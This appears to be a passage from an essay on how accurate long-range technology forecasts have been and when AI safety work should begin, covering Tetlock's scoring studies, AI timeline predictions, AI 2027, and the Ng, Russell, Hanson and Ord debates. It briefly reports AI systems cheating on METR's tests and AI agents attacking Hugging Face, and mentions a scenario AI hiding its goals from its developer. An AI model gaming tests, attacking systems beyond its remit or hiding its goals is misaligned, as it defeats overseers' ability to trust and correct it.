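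Large stakes do not determine whether the duty is to hasten the singularity or to guard against its dangers. Thorstad recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to bring the singularity about sooner, and in 2001 called reaching it as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". By 2010 he and his colleagues there were writing about how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The stakes were enormous both times, but his view of how such AI would behave had changed.

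## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

The researcher who asked two advisers about her distant project could not choose between their estimates because she had no reason to trust one adviser over the other. A record of past forecasts might give her a reason. If people who predict events ten or more years ahead do no better than guessing, neither the optimist's 2% nor the pessimist's 0.001% deserves much weight.

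### Keeping score

Unless a forecaster says 0% or 100%, no single outcome can prove her right or wrong. Researchers therefore use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability she gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that some AI system will pass an exam by December. Her score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it passes and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

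A single good score could be luck, so researchers average scores over many questions. They also need a baseline, because good scores are easy to get when events are rare. If one in ten events happens, someone who always forecasts 10% averages 0.09 without knowing which ones will happen. Forecasters show skill only if they do better than that baseline.

### Why old predictions teach so little

Most long-range predictions can't be scored in this way. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for a track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His employer, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to know how far to rely on such forecasts when making grants. He found a few large studies of old predictions and commissioned a follow-up to one, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

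Many predictions are too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. That came true if "wide access" means thousands of people, but not if it means billions. Other predictions are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources for checking it gave substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

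A list of hits and misses is of limited use if the forecasters never said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time was well calibrated if she was 50% sure of each, but overconfident if she was 90% sure. Muehlhauser also found that the studies rarely included a simple method for comparison, such as extending the existing trend, so he couldn't tell whether the questions had been hard. The forecasters also had little reason to try to be accurate, because as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies ever went back to check the answers.

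His review undermines the usual arguments for and against long-range forecasting, which tend to rely on lists of famous successes or failures. Such lists don't show how often forecasters succeed.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had data without most of these faults. In 1988 and 1997, alongside a larger project on expert political judgement, he asked people for probabilities of events up to 25 years away. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

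Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. For each of 21 possible nuclear powers, they estimated the chance of an official declaration, backed by a test explosion, that it had nuclear weapons within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock counted people as experts if they had worked professionally on the subject. Across the two years, fifteen were experts on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists.

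The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" is the share of cases in which the change happened.

| Subject and horizon | Base rate | Always predicting no change | Always giving the base rate | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
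| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, experts forecast more accurately than generalists. Over 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. When experts put a country's chances above 50%, the prediction failed 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan carried out nuclear tests in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

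Experts were no more accurate than non-experts at forecasting border changes. Both groups still beat the base rate, which is harder than it looks because nobody in 1997 could have known how many borders would change by 2022.

This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast so far ahead, but it is narrow. All the nuclear successes come from three countries. Tetlock and his colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and they describe their study as small and flawed. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to round their answers to the nearest ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero.

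*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* also measures this skill by the chance that a forecaster rated a change that happened as more likely than one that didn't. For 25-year nuclear forecasts, that chance was 97% for specialists and 89% for generalists. The article attributes such high figures to some mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters. A commentary, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, welcomes the study as systematic but classes even these forecasts as medium-term.

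The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave less for the later dates than this formula implies. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that these forecasters stayed too close to their first answer, though the formula is right only if the risk is constant. Someone who estimates the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next two years, and then in the next twenty, could easily make the same mistake.

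Unlike a border change, a singularity has never happened, so it has no base rate. The closest parallel in the study is nuclear war. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave it a 5% chance within ten years, and the other forecasters gave it 13%. No war came, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. We can't tell from a single outcome whether the experts had judged the risk well or were lucky.

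Anyone who called a singularity unlikely in 1997 has a good score for the same reason. If it had happened, the Brier score would have barely separated a forecaster who gave it 1%, and scored 0.98, from one who gave it 0.1%, and scored 0.998. For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome and drops the minus sign. The penalties are then 4.6 and 6.9, so the forecaster who gave the lower probability does much worse.

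### Always twenty years away

Forecasts of AI have been much less impressive. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Predictions made around the same time often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 they classed as expert, 21 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions in the collection had already failed, and these had placed it equally far ahead.

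They also tested the joke that AI researchers always expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. It isn't true, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

Armstrong and Sotala had good reason to expect poor results. Experts tend to judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may wait twenty years to find out. The kind of work that remains also matters, because people can estimate fairly well how long hard work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Many forecasters argued that AI would come once computers were fast enough, without showing that no new ideas were needed.

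The study's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. This was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had read as "expert" apparently recorded whether a prediction *relied* on expert authority, which is a different matter. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

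| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, but the groups seem to differ. People who worked on general AI expected it soonest, perhaps because they knew more about it or because people who expect it soon are more likely to work on it.

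Even after the correction, every group except the last still tends to predict AI in about twenty years. A forecaster following that habit in 2012 would have named a year between 2027 and 2037, which is close to the range of informed estimates in late 2026. If human-level AI arrives then, the twenty-year forecast will have been right after half a century of being wrong. Today's forecasters have one advantage over their predecessors: they also make predictions about the next six or twelve months, so they can find out quickly when their methods fail.

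### The dispute over futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and Dan Luu, a software engineer, each examined the records of people who had predicted the future of technology in general. Karnofsky thought the record was fine, while Luu thought it was poor.

Karnofsky argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that nobody can foresee such things. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he wrote that a fair test would examine predictions by a group of thoughtful people who had not become famous for being right. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and paid a research firm, Arb, to find and grade the predictions in their non-fiction. Most of these predictions were about events at least thirty years ahead.

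| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, leaving out ambiguous | Share right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov's predictions impressed Karnofsky. In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Of the 17 difficult predictions by Heinlein that Arb could judge true or false, only one came true.

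Luu took his futurists from Wikipedia's list so that he couldn't choose people to suit his conclusion. By his count, 7% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions were accurate, as were 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's and 10% of the business speaker Patrick Dixon's. He gave no figure for several others because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future.

These are different people, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Kurzweil is a better case for comparing methods, because several people have graded him:

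- Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86%. They count 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two out.
- Luu checked the Wikipedia list that one such admirer had cited and got 7%.
- A project in 2013 examined what Kurzweil had said in 1999 about 2009. It found about as many predictions true or weakly true as false or weakly false.
- A follow-up in 2020 examined what he had said in 1999 about 2019. The false and weakly false predictions outnumbered the others by almost three to one.

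The difference comes partly from which predictions each grader used and partly from how lenient each was. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Worldwide, life expectancy was rising by about 0.3 years a year. A lenient grader could give some credit because people were living longer, but Luu would not, because the claim was about the rate.

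Karnofsky is similarly generous in judging one of his examples. Clarke wrote in 1964 that, perhaps within fifty years, a man might conduct his business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Karnofsky counts this as correct by assuming that Clarke meant a business call. If Clarke meant a whole career, many people who have tried to work across a twelve-hour time difference would dispute the forecast.

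Karnofsky also chose not to consider how confident his writers were, and this affects the verdict more than any single grade. He mentions *The Year 2000*, a celebrated book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, whose forecasts came true about 45% of the time. Muehlhauser had called the two men grossly overconfident because he read them as being 90 to 95% sure. Karnofsky considers 45% respectable for interesting questions. Both can be right, as Brier scores show (lower is better). Someone who gives each forecast a 45% chance, and is right 45% of the time, scores about 0.25. Someone who is right equally often but says 90% each time scores 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

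Karnofsky and Luu also studied the record for different reasons. Karnofsky needed to show only that long-range predictions are not worthless, to support his case for taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Luu wanted to know which methods to trust for forecasting the next fifty years. He found that the accurate predictors had deep knowledge of one field, while the poor ones applied one big idea to everything and rarely examined their past mistakes. Kurzweil's big idea was accelerating growth. He plotted the falling cost of computing and extended the curve at a time when, Luu recalls, engineers generally expected performance gains to slow.

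Luu admits a weakness in this comparison. No one on Wikipedia's list had a good record, so he chose the accurate predictors from memory, and people tend to remember those who turned out to be right. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, was right every time, mostly because he bet against other people's rash predictions. That is a good way to win bets, but it gives little idea of what will happen instead.

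Karnofsky gives practitioners a reason to listen to forecasts, but Luu's account is more useful to them because it shows how to question one. They can ask whether the forecast depends on the shape of a curve or on knowledge of what has been producing the curve.

### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of each of the next five years. He expected companies to train huge models on images as well as text, chatbots to become popular, and programmers to get more out of the models by having them work in organised steps. He expected the age of the AI assistant to begin in 2026.

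Much of this looks accurate five years later. Some of the dates he gave were too late. He thought AI would match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced a system that played at about that level. His forecasts about society were less accurate. He expected propaganda and censorship to split the internet into rival ideological territories, which has happened much less than he described.

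The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2025 that a reader who missed the date on Kokotajlo's scenario might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander is hardly independent, because he helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, and an overall impression is easier to give than a score.

That scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025. It tells the story of a fictional company whose AI systems take over its programming in early 2027 and then its research, and reach superintelligence around the end of the year. It made enough numerical predictions to be graded. For example, it predicted that by the middle of 2025 the best coding agents would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks. In August the best published scores were about 75%.

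AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI matching the best human programmers 23 months later, in March 2027. When its authors graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to "more like 75%". If progress had continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the 23 months would have become 35, and the date would have moved to about March 2028. At 75%, it would have moved to about November 2027.

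The forecasters graded their own scenario, which warrants some suspicion, but their grade implied that they had predicted progress too fast. A bigger problem is that a figure like 65% combines measures that have little in common, so different weights would give a different pace. Lifland and colleagues later found that reality was five months ahead of the scenario, but they relied on METR's uncertain estimate of the speed of AI research. Progress may have sped up during 2026, or the two comparisons may have measured different things.

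Neither grade is much evidence about the singularity. The predictions for 2025 concerned better coding agents, larger data centres and higher revenue, all of which the forecasters could extrapolate from existing trends. The intelligence explosion comes later in the story and depends on how much AI speeds up its own improvement. Good grades on the 2025 predictions are evidence that the forecasters understand the industry, but someone could accept all of those predictions and still reject the intelligence explosion.

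### The sceptics' errors

People who expected slow progress have also made poor forecasts, and some of the clearest failures came from professional forecasters. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt arranged for a panel of them to predict AI's performance on several tests a year ahead. They expected the best system to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, but it solved 50%.

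The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran a larger tournament in 2022. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. "Superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range political questions, gave this a 2.3% chance, and experts in the relevant fields gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Those forecasts therefore have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

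These forecasts covered only one to three years, so a long horizon does not explain their errors. Evidently, forecasters with a good record in politics were not as accurate about AI. But the panels were wrong about test results, and a system can win a mathematics medal without changing the economy. Someone who underestimated AI's performance on these tests might still be right that transformative AI is a long way off.

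Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a much longer forecast. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several centuries. He had three main reasons:

- *Innovation is rarely lumpy.* Lumpiness is Hanson's term for how far progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He therefore thought a sudden arrival was unlikely.
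- *Earlier booms had looked just as exciting.* In each of them people pointed to astonishing demonstrations, and he saw nothing out of line in AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best Go players.
- *Experienced researchers thought the goal was far off.* In 2012 he had calculated a date from their estimates of how much progress their own fields had made. If, to take an invented figure, a field has covered a tenth of the distance in twenty years, it needs another 180 at the same speed.

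He knew that surveys of AI researchers gave shorter timelines, usually forty or fifty years, but he distrusted them because the answers changed with the wording of the questions. Grace and colleagues later found this effect in their 2023 survey.

Hanson's forecast will be wrong if human-level AI arrives before 2119, and it had not arrived by late 2026. But some of the basis for his forecast has changed. He said he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience of AI who thought the field had almost reached human-level AI. By late 2026 such people, including Shane Legg, were easy to find. The 2012 calculation also assumed a constant speed of progress, so it fails if progress speeds up.

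His point about lumpiness has held up better, because small steps can follow one another quickly. It gives a reason to expect warning before powerful AI arrives, which was part of his case for leaving most safety work until later, but it doesn't show that powerful AI is far off. To argue that, he also had to claim that most of the progress was still to come, and he based that claim on the researchers' judgement.

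The errors on the two sides fit a pattern described in *Futurism's Track Record*, a post that presents its claims as impressions from reading old predictions, not as a systematic survey. According to the post, respectable opinion almost always underestimates what will become technically possible. Futurists are better at judging what is possible, but their dates are often too early, and they are no better than anyone else at foreseeing social effects. Kurzweil fits this description well. Kokotajlo fits it in part, since he was too early about coding agents in 2025 but too late about Diplomacy.

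Practitioners should therefore not correct every forecast in the same direction. They have good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will fail a particular test for years to come, and separate reasons to doubt forecasts that name the year when AI will transform society.

### Can a wrong scenario be useful?

Defenders of scenarios often answer complaints about accuracy by saying that accuracy isn't the purpose. A scenario gets people to rehearse decisions they haven't yet had to make, and this may be useful even if events turn out differently.

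The standard example is the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s its planners, led by Pierre Wack, wrote scenarios in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price rose sharply. When this happened in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about how to respond, and by Wack's account they adapted faster than their competitors. This is one company's success as told by the man who ran the exercise, and firms whose scenarios didn't help them have had less reason to write about them.

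Experimental results are more mixed. Paul Schoemaker, a management researcher who had worked with Shell's planners, reported in 1993 that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through several scenarios. This should usually be an improvement, since most people's ranges are too narrow.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock described asking experts to imagine in detail how various political futures might come about. Each future then seemed more likely to them, until the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Their forecasts became less accurate, and accuracy fell most among the open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters.

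Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 why a vivid story is persuasive. They asked some professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations that year. They asked others for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would also break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the whole story easier to believe.

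*AI 2027* has the same appeal. Each added detail makes the story more convincing, even though it also makes the story less likely to come true exactly as written. Readers probably learn something about how a company might hand over its research to AI, but they probably also come away more confident in the 2027 date than the scenario justifies.

These findings are compatible if scenarios help people consider more possibilities but are a poor guide to how likely each one is. A team that tests AI systems could read *AI 2027* to find events it has no plan for, such as an AI system hiding its goals from the company training it, and get probability estimates from other sources. Reading two or three scenarios with different endings should also help, because Schoemaker's subjects worked with several, and a single story is more likely to narrow people's expectations.

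None of these studies involved people preparing for advanced AI. A fair test would have one group of safety researchers work through a scenario while another group spent the same number of hours reading ordinary technical reports. Each group would then list the problems it intended to prepare for, and a few years later someone would check which list included more of the problems that arose.

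## Should the work wait until the technology is closer?

Scenarios may help a team find problems to prepare for, but the team still has to decide when to start. Even someone who takes the singularity seriously might leave the work to people ten or twenty years from now, who will know far more about the machines but may have too little time to prepare.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the best-known case for leaving the problem alone. In early 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, an interviewer asked him about AI wiping out humanity. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he answers that he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people may colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and pollution may then kill many of them, but "it's just not productive to work on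 that right now". He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't object to others starting committees on killer robots, but didn't want to be on one.

Ng's comparison combines two claims, that the danger was hundreds or even thousands of years away and that nobody knew how to do productive work on it. Either could be true without the other. A doctor may know that an epidemic will arrive next winter without knowing how to treat it, and an engineer can start building a sea wall that nobody will need for a century.

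Ng supported the claim that human-level AI was far off with an example from translation. Computers had read more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. That is a reason to think something was missing, but it doesn't show how long it would take to find. In a Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, Ng wrote that everyone in his field hoped for a breakthrough and that none of them could predict when one would come. Someone who can't predict a breakthrough has little basis for saying it is centuries away. Informed estimates of human-level AI now start at 2027, so "hundreds of years" looks much too long, though no one has yet built a machine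 that proves it wrong.

Stuart Russell replied to Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. In his example, if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to respond, because nobody could know in advance how long the response would take. He made a similar point in his book *Human Compatible* with a story, retold in Time, in which an advanced alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office.

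These examples address the claim that the technology is too distant to work on, but not the claim that early work wouldn't be useful. Engineers facing an asteroid could measure its orbit and start designing something to deflect it, whereas researchers in 2019 didn't know when superintelligent AI might be built or how it would be designed.

Russell also argued against waiting by comparing AI development to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. In this comparison, companies were already preparing for the launch by spending heavily on more capable AI, and engineers can work on an air supply before a launch. For Russell, the equivalent of the air supply is a replacement for what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have specified.

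Later research counts against Ng's claim about usefulness. Within about two years of his interview, Christiano, Amodei and others had trained agents on people's choices between video clips, without anyone having to write the objective by hand. But their success doesn't show that researchers could have made progress on dangers unique to superhuman machines.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson agreed that AI would eventually deserve a great deal of effort. In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, he argued that people should usually wait for a problem to take substantial form before trying to solve it, and that anyone who wants to start earlier must show why this problem is an exception. He gave several reasons:

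- *Later workers know more.* They will know how the systems are built, how they fit into the economy, and on what terms people buy and use them.
- *Saved resources grow.* Money spent on analysis today is not available later. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson adds that investing it would pay for far more analysis when the time comes. At a real return of 3% a year, for example, $100 becomes about $181 after twenty years.
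- *Useful safety work needs concrete designs.* Engineers check a nuclear power station by imagining that each part fails, or each pair of parts, and working out what would happen. They can do this for accidents that never occur, but only if they have a particular design in front of them.
- *A field built too early goes to waste.* Hanson asks his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war, or police invasions of privacy.

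The year-1000 example makes the case for waiting look stronger than it is. Hanson's underlying rule is that people should start building a field roughly as far ahead of when they need it as it takes to build. If that takes 20 years, starting a thousand years ahead is absurd, but starting 25 years ahead is about right. The example therefore persuades only someone who already agrees with Hanson that human-level AI is at least a century away.

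His point about concrete designs is stronger, and there is evidence for it: MIRI's mathematics didn't help with the systems of the 2020s. But researchers don't always need the final design, since the maze with red doors was enough to suggest experiments on simple agents.

Saving resources for later also works only if the best opportunities are still open then. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview* argues that some of them disappear. Today's research influences which kind of advanced AI people eventually build, and some kinds may be harder to control than others. If a line of research looks dangerous and is still decades from success, researchers might agree to pursue a different one. Once a working program is on a public website, it is too late to get everyone to agree not to run it. Hanson acknowledged one such case, weapons that every country would be better off without if all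 agreed in time, but he doubted that AI would present many.

He never recommended doing nothing. Somebody has to keep asking whether the time has come, and know enough about the subject to answer. He thought a dozen people might be enough for this, and would accept up to a hundred if their work also advanced other subjects, such as decision theory. They could set up a system to track progress, so that everyone else would know when to begin. He also feared that false alarms in the meantime would make people ignore a real one.

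### Why waiting depends on lumpiness

Hanson recognised that his advice would be wrong if AI arrived in one large jump. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any moment, the chance is 1 in 200 every year, including next year. Hanson called that "pretty high" and accepted that people had better do something about it. But if it depends on thousands of small improvements, early and late ones largely cancel out. He suggested that the total time would then vary by about 10%, from 180 to 220 years. The chance of its arriving in the next twenty years would be almost nil, so his advice would hold.

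Lumpiness also determines whether small accidents come before large ones. Car crashes are frequent and mostly local, so engineers can learn from them. Hanson imagines a taxi company that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. Rival systems of similar ability would limit the damage any one of them could do, much as other armies limit an army whose generals stop obeying the government. A system that suddenly moved far ahead would have no such rivals, and it might have caused no earlier, smaller accidents to learn from.

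Hanson used citation patterns as evidence that research isn't very lumpy. The most-cited papers account for a relatively small share of all citations, and the pattern is the same in every field. The reply to his interview points out that mathematics and engineering also follow this pattern, yet have produced sudden advances. The Poincaré conjecture went unproved for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002, and many people refused to believe in the Wright brothers' aeroplane even after public demonstrations. These examples show that citation patterns can't rule out a sudden arrival of AI, though they don't show that it will happen.

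Hanson described a better test, in which practitioners could build AI systems with different architectures, or overall designs, and vary the amount of work put into each. If a better architecture improved performance a hundredfold, rather than by 10%, whoever discovered it could leap far ahead. Hanson said that evidence of such large jumps would change his mind.

Even gradual progress might leave too little time. If making advanced AI safe takes five years longer than building it, people will have dangerous systems before they have the remedy. The reply to Hanson describes how this could happen over a decade or two. Accidents get worse each year, and people propose fixes, but the fixes either fail or make the systems less effective, so developers carry on with the more powerful designs. A company that can reproduce a fault may not know how to correct it. Waiting is safe only if progress comes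 in small steps and people can correct each fault before the next system makes it worse.

By 2026 some of the small accidents had happened. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hanson had expected roughly this order, with visible failures coming before any catastrophe. In 2019 he said it was a fine time to work on problems people could already see. By that standard, work on cheating and on containing AI agents is no longer premature, whether or not he was right in 2019 to advise waiting.

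### Work that keeps its value

Hanson mostly discussed when to work on AI safety as a whole. Toby Ord had already argued that different kinds of work are best done at different times. His 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, concerns risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

Ord says the main reason for delay is nearsightedness: the further off a threat is, the less people know about its form, its likelihood and the best way to reduce it. He imagines someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI was not the greatest danger, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. She would not be to blame for failing to foresee this, but she could have relied less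 on luck by starting later.

Course setting and self-improvement both favour starting early. Course setting means finding out whether people are working on the right things and redirecting them if they are not. The longer they go in the wrong direction, the more effort they lose. Self-improvement is more useful the earlier it happens. A student who takes a degree at 20 has more years to use it than one who takes it at 50, and an organisation that learns early to run itself well benefits in the same way.

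Early work can also bring in more money or people. Ord estimates that an early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of work later. He warns that growing too fast may change a movement's values or cause it to collapse, and that growth slows once the most easily interested people have joined.

Ord is least sure about the consideration of serial depth. Some research may consist of stages that have to follow one another, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. The business examples Ord knew of suggested starting only a couple of years early. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he gives an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their numbers of nuclear bombers, and each needed proof that the other had done so. Somebody eventually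 thought of sawing the bombers in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord says that people have this kind of idea only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time. But the bombers already existed when people were thinking about this problem, so Hanson could use the same example.

Ord concluded that people should spend more of the following decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the specific research for later. Nearsightedness about the future reduces the value of money, influence and general skills less, because people can redirect them as they learn more. He allowed some early research if it served these purposes, such as by showing whether a risk was credible or persuading academics to take the subject seriously. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published two years later, is specific research of this kind.

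### Spreading effort over possible dates

Ord's advice works less well if AI arrives before the growth has had time to help. Owen Cotton-Barratt observed in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives early, whereas many others will be able to prepare for AI that arrives late. He argued that a little extra work may therefore do more good if aimed at the early case, even though that case is less likely.

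His model compares AI that arrives "soon", within twenty years, with AI that arrives "later", in the fifty years after that. It assumes that nobody knows how hard either safety problem is, so the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work it receives. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher-year is worth about ten times as much at 10 as at 100.

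The value of extra work on the soon case, divided by the value of extra work on the later case, is the product of three ratios. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of them from between five and eight researchers at his institute:

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI comes soon, compared with later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work to the soon case, compared with the later case | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
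| Total work that the later case will receive, compared with the soon case | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

Multiplying the medians gives 3.3, which implies that extra work on AI that comes soon is about three times as valuable as extra work on AI that comes later, even though the researchers thought AI was between four and five times less likely to come soon.

This calculation assumes that present work does not affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt therefore built another model at the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in all the work ever done on a problem stays a 1% increase from then on. The date no longer matters in this model, and a 1% increase takes less work if the problem has received little so far. The median estimate was that the later case had already received three times as much work as the soon case. Multiplying 3 by 0.22 gives 0.66,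 so in this model work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the soon case.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that a very good opportunity in one could easily beat an ordinary opportunity in the other. He also suggested, more tentatively, that people were neglecting the possibility that AI would come soon. The estimates are too uncertain to support a stronger conclusion. Multiplying the lowest figure in each row of the table gives 0.12, which strongly favours the later case, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt recommended more work on estimating the ratios. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, the Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $119,670 for him to study the question.

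His "soon" period ends in 2035. If AI arrives within his seventy years, a ratio of 0.22 implies an 18% chance of it arriving in the first twenty. Many forecasters in late 2026 would give a much higher figure, which strengthens the case for the work he thought people were neglecting.

### A worked example

As a rough estimate, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or on finding a better direction could produce "ten times as much value". The following example uses these figures only as an illustration.

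Suppose a researcher has one year of work to give. She can do specific research now, save the year and do it in twenty years, or spend the year now on growth, perhaps by training students who will do the research later. Let a year of research done in twenty years be worth 1 if the event she is preparing for hasn't happened by then. Research done now is worth 0.1. Ord says growth is ten times as valuable, but not exactly what he is comparing it to. If he means later research, growth is worth 10.

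Now let *q* be the probability that the event comes within the twenty years. If it does, the research she was saving for later never happens and the students aren't ready, so both choices are worth nothing. Research done now is worth 0.1 either way. The expected values are:

- *Specific research now:* 0.1
- *Waiting:* 1 − *q*
- *Growth now:* 10 × (1 − *q*)

Research now is therefore better than waiting only if *q* exceeds 0.9, and better than growth only if *q* exceeds 0.99. If the event has the same chance *p* of happening every year, *q* is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. The table gives the results for Hanson's *p* of 1 in 200 and for a *p* of 1 in 5.

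| Yearly chance | *q* over 20 years | Specific research now | Waiting | Growth now |
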